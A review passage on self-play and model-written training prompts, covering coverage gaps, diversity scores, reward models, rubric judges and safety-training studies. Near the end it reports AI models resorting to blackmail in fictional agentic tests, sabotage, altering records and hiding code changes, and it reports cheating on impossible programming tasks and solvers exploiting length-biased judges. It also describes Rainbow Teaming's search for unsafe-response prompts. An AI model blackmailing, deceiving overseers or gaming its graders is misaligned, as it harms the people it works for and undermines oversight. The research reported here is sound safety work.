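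The choice can be hard to notice when it happens during filtering. Bailey and colleagues started with a much larger collection of theorems, then removed those that earlier models proved easily and those that a language model judged impossible to prove. This makes sense for studying hard problems, but the remaining targets no longer represent the whole collection. Their main results count solved targets from this filtered set, so they don't show whether the solver improved at other kinds of mathematics.

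Documents cover more subjects than a short list does, but someone also chooses their proportions. Fan and colleagues took half of DARC's documents from a mathematics collection and half from general web text, so a proposer that matched this mix exactly would base half its questions on the mathematics collection. A developer who wanted a medical assistant would need a different mix, even if DARC's questions were as varied as its documents.

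An explicit list of domains or set of documents has an advantage over a proposer's habits because other people can inspect it and point out what is missing. It also lets a developer who knows what the model is for allocate training accordingly.

Liu and colleagues propose that the proposer write search queries based on the solver's failures or the verifier's disagreements, then turn the results into new tasks. This could reach subjects that no one thought to include. But if the proposer kept searching for a subject it already covered, such as algebra, the new tasks would not broaden coverage. To avoid this, the model would have to recognize what it doesn't know, which Liu and colleagues describe as a hard research problem.

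## Prompts without a checkable answer

No program can check a short story, advice to someone in debt, or a refusal of a dangerous request against an answer key. Two very different answers may both be good, and people may disagree about which is better.

Self-consistency, the usual measure of difficulty, also doesn't work for these prompts. If R-Zero's solver gives ten different answers to a mathematics question, the question is probably hard or badly posed, but ten different poems about autumn only show that the request was open-ended. R-Zero would discard the poem request anyway, because its self-consistency would be close to zero and fall outside R-Zero's difficulty window.

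### A varied set with a dangerous gap

For prompts about advice or safe behavior, the rarest situations may matter most. Suppose a developer wants a health-advice assistant to handle 20 kinds of request. The table compares two large prompt sets. To keep the arithmetic simple, requests of the same kind count as identical and requests of different kinds as unrelated.

| Prompt set | Average distance between prompts | Vendi score | Kinds missing |
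|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds at 7% each and ten at 3% each | 0.94 | 18.4 | 0 |
| Nineteen kinds in equal shares | 0.95 | 19.0 | 1 |

The set with a missing kind of request scores higher on both measures. This hardly matters if the missing requests are about which sunscreen to buy, but it matters a lot if they come from people who mention in passing that they are about to stop taking a strong sedative, since stopping suddenly can cause seizures.

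An average test score can hide the gap too. If one in 1,000 real conversations is of this kind, an assistant that mishandled all of these would lose only 0.1 percentage points. To find the problem, the developer has to think of the situation and test it separately.

### Language Self-Play

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer key with a *reward model*, which predicts how much people would like an answer. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct played both proposer and solver. The solver earned the reward model's score, and the proposer earned the negative of the solver's average score, so the proposer gained most from requests that led to low-scoring answers.

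A request may get a low score because it is hard, because it is impossible, or because the reward model scores the kind of answer it needs poorly. The published examples move closer to impossible as training continues. After 500 iterations, the proposer generates a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it generates a request for a working submarine that can dive to 100 meters on the air in one scuba tank.

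In some experiments, the loop eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense." With one reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help. The answers became less varied, but that doesn't show that the requests had narrowed.

To fix this, Kuba and colleagues added a quality score to both roles' rewards. The original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, with two points for a clear request and five for a helpful, well-written response. They report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

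The method was tested on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. Because ties are possible, an unchanged model would win about a third of the comparisons.

| Training | Win rate from the original model | Win rate after earlier training on existing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Existing prompts only | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
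| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

Self-play nearly matched training on existing prompts, and with the quality score it could improve results beyond what that training achieved. The further gains were uneven. The win rate on Vicuna, a set of open-ended conversational requests, rose from 28.7% to 46.3%, but performance fell on Koala, which contains requests like those chatbot users write.

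Kuba and colleagues think the loss on Koala probably comes from the orderly style of the self-written requests. The quality score could make this worse, because it rewards clear, well-structured requests while real users often write vague ones. The researchers call for more diverse requests in future work, but they don't report how varied theirs were.

### SCOPE's tasks and rubrics

Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, use documents to make the scoring more specific. The proposer, the solver and a judge all start as copies of the same model, and the judge never changes. Each task goes through four steps:

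1. The proposer receives a Wikipedia article and a task type, which is long-form question answering, summarization, planning or writing. It searches for related material and writes a task.
2. The judge rejects the task if it isn't grounded in the article or if the solver couldn't tell which people or things it refers to.
3. The judge uses the article to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer.
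4. The solver, which can search but doesn't receive the article, answers eight times. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and an answer's score is the share it meets.

The proposer earns most when the average score is 0.5, and the solver trains on tasks with averages between 0.2 and 0.8. This copies the usual difficulty window from right-or-wrong scoring, where an average of 0.5 means that half the answers were right and GRPO can compare good answers with bad ones. With a rubric, though, all eight answers might meet the same four of eight criteria. The proposer would then earn the full difficulty reward for a task whose rubric scores give the solver nothing to learn from. Kwan and colleagues justify their reward with a formula for the *largest* possible variation in scores at each average, which doesn't rule out identical scores.

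They trained three models for three rounds and compared the results with reinforcement learning on about 9,000 curated prompts. GPT-5.4 mini scored the answers on eight open-ended benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

With Qwen3-8B, the average kept rising through round six, when it reached 44.8, but each round from the third on added less than the one before. Freezing the proposer after round one limited the round-three average to 40.5 because the proposer's tasks became too easy.

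When the researchers removed the judge's checks on new tasks, the average fell to 37.4 by round three, slightly below the untrained model. They say the proposer drifted toward a narrow range of generic tasks that ignored the article but still earned middling scores. They don't report a measure of the tasks' variety, so the evidence for this narrowing is mainly their description.

### Leaving out one kind of task

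Kwan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B without each task type in turn, which is close to a direct test of a gap in coverage.

| Training tasks | Average of eight benchmarks | Creative writing | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 37.7 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| All four types | 43.1 | 28.4 | 28.1 |
| Without writing | 41.2 | 20.3 | 30.2 |
| Without planning | 41.4 | 25.5 | 30.9 |
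| Without summarization | 41.5 | 26.3 | 28.9 |
| Without long-form questions | 40.0 | 24.3 | 30.5 |

Leaving out writing tasks lowered the average score by only 1.9 points, about the same as leaving out planning or summarization. But the creative writing score fell by 8.1 points, to below that of the untrained model. Training on other tasks had apparently made the model worse at creative writing, and this barely showed in the average.

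The health scores were higher whenever any one of the four types was missing, which complicates the case for breadth. The differences are small enough that chance could explain some of them. Still, adding one type of task doesn't necessarily help with all the others.

### How far to trust the judge

SCOPE's judge writes rubrics and grades answers, and writing the rubrics turned out to be harder. In a test with Qwen3-8B, changing the size of the grading model between 4 and 32 billion parameters moved the benchmark average by only 0.7 points. Using a 4-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics lowered the average by 2.8 points. Its rubrics often left out details from the article, so almost any answer on the right topic could pass. Using a 32-billion-parameter model to write the rubrics gave an average only 0.5 points higher than using an 8-billion-parameter one.

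The better rubrics tend to require particular dates, amounts of money and names. This is a sensible way to score a research summary, but a story could include every required fact and still be dull.

The judge also tended to give higher scores to longer answers, so SCOPE reduces the reward for answers of more than 1,024 tokens. Without this penalty, the solver cut back its reasoning to make room for longer answers, and the average fell sharply to 32.8.

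*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* tested nine judge models for this kind of weakness, using 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without a rubric, no better than guessing between two answers, and from 64% to 84% with one. These cases were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't describe ordinary accuracy, but training rewards a solver for finding such cases.

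The survey also lists the lack of a difficulty measure as an open problem. Without a measure of the solver's performance, a proposer may swing between trivial tasks and ones the solver can't do. The survey suggests making tasks more complex once the solver's success rate passes a threshold, but this requires a measure of success, which open-ended tasks lack. A judge's score could stand in for it, but would have the weaknesses described above.

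Examples written by people may increase variety. In the survey, models were asked for 1,000 requests, and the variety of those requests was measured with Vendi scores. Without examples, the highest score was 12.0, from DeepSeek-V4. Prompting that drew on all 175 tasks in the *Self-Instruct* seed pool raised the score to 29.1, above the pool's own 20.0.

### Early model-written prompts for safe conduct

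Developers used model-written prompts to train safe behavior before the current self-play methods existed. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to critique and revise its own harmful answers according to written principles. The training used 42,496 prompts that people wrote to draw out harmful answers, plus 140,335 that a pretrained model generated when given a few examples.

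For the reinforcement learning stage, models wrote another 491,142 prompts of this kind and 474,300 ordinary requests for help. The full set, which also included 135,296 human-written requests for help, had about 1.28 million prompts, 86% of them model-written. The researchers expected that using more principles would make behavior more diverse, but they didn't study this quantitatively. They report the number of prompts but not how much of the range of harmful situations the prompts cover.

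A large prompt set didn't keep the answers varied. Models trained for too long could use the same reassuring phrases in their answers to most of the harmful prompts.

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) made the intended coverage explicit in *Rainbow Teaming*. They used a version of MAP-Elites to build an archive of prompts that led a model to respond unsafely. The archive has a cell for each of the 100 combinations of ten risk categories and ten request styles.

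Researchers built 15 archives of prompts for Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to give safe refusals to the prompts in 12 of them, and kept the other three for testing. After training, the share of the 300 test prompts that drew an unsafe response fell from 92% to 0.3%. The model's scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than a point.

A new search on the retrained model produced a final archive in which 39% of the prompts drew an unsafe response. The 300 test prompts had come from searches against the original model, so the 0.3% shows that training fixed the kinds of failure those searches had found. The new search found remaining failures under the same 100 labels, so filling every cell of the archive had clearly not covered everything inside each cell.

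### Training on situations unlike the tests

By 2026, developers were testing whether good conduct carries over to situations unlike those in the training prompts. If it does, a prompt set might not need to include every dangerous situation.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests where they acted on their own. It attributes the behavior mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. Those chats covered many topics but only one type of setting.

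Anthropic tried two kinds of training data to make Claude Sonnet 4 less likely to act unethically in pursuit of a goal. One used scenarios much like the tests, in which the AI itself could reach its goal by doing something unethical. The other used chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude wrote these chats from separate sections of its constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it should have. For a given section, it invented a scenario, then drafted and revised the user's message. It then wrote an answer and rewrote it to fit the constitution better.

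| Training material | Approximate size in tokens | Misaligned behavior in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, ordinary good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, answers with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 1% |

Training on the advice chats worked as well as training on about 28 times as much test-like material, and the resulting model also did best overall on a broader automated assessment. But the two sets differ in more than their prompts, and much of the advantage could come from better answers. Skipping the final rewrite of the answers raised the advice model's rate to 19%, while skipping the revision of the users' messages raised it only to 2%.

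Another experiment kept the users' messages the same and varied only the setting, by adding definitions of tools the model didn't need and more varied background instructions. The model then improved somewhat faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. This is good evidence that a list of topics doesn't fully describe coverage for conduct training. Kutasov and colleagues don't report what share of possible settings their prompts cover.

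*Constitutional adapters* (2026) adapts their method after a similar disappointment, in which small add-ons to a model, trained on harmful requests, generalized poorly to new kinds of attack. The researchers then generated scenarios that put pressure on principles from Claude's constitution, and used a handbook about careful work as a control. The paper reports similar diversity statistics for its filtered sets of documents, even though the principles behind them were quite different. The similarity makes the comparison fairer, but it also illustrates how little such statistics reveal about what a set covers.

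### OpenAI's traits and domains

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes a similar effort at OpenAI. The team defined 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model received one trait and one domain and wrote a realistic conversation in which behaving well was difficult. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good response. The 180 possible combinations work like the cells of an archive, but the paper doesn't report how varied the conversations are within each combination.

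These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model trained with the same amount of computing power on only the standard data. The model trained with the new conversations scored higher on 44 of 53 outside tests, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Its improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and its decline was significant on three.

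One published example resembles the missing request in the health example. In it, a user who is about to stop taking a sedative asks only for calming films to watch. The comparison model recommends films, while the other model warns about seizures and urges the user to talk to a doctor or pharmacist first.

To test transfer, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one model only on health conversations. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On impossible programming tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Another model, trained without health or science conversations, still improved on health tests.

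These results suggest that safe conduct doesn't require training prompts from every domain. They don't show that one domain is as good as twelve, because the paper reports the health-only results on a different set of tests. An average gain across tests also can't rule out failures in rare situations that the tests don't cover.

The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests when the researchers used the original criteria for the reward, but on none when they kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness instead. Prompts that cover the right range of behavior can therefore fail to teach it if the reward doesn't distinguish good conduct from ordinary helpfulness.

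Earlier training also affects what a model learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them identically. The models could generalize to different values depending on the documents.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and can't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere. After results on the original blackmail tests improved, Anthropic explored a broader range of simulated workplaces and found other failures in AI agents, including altering records and hiding a code change.
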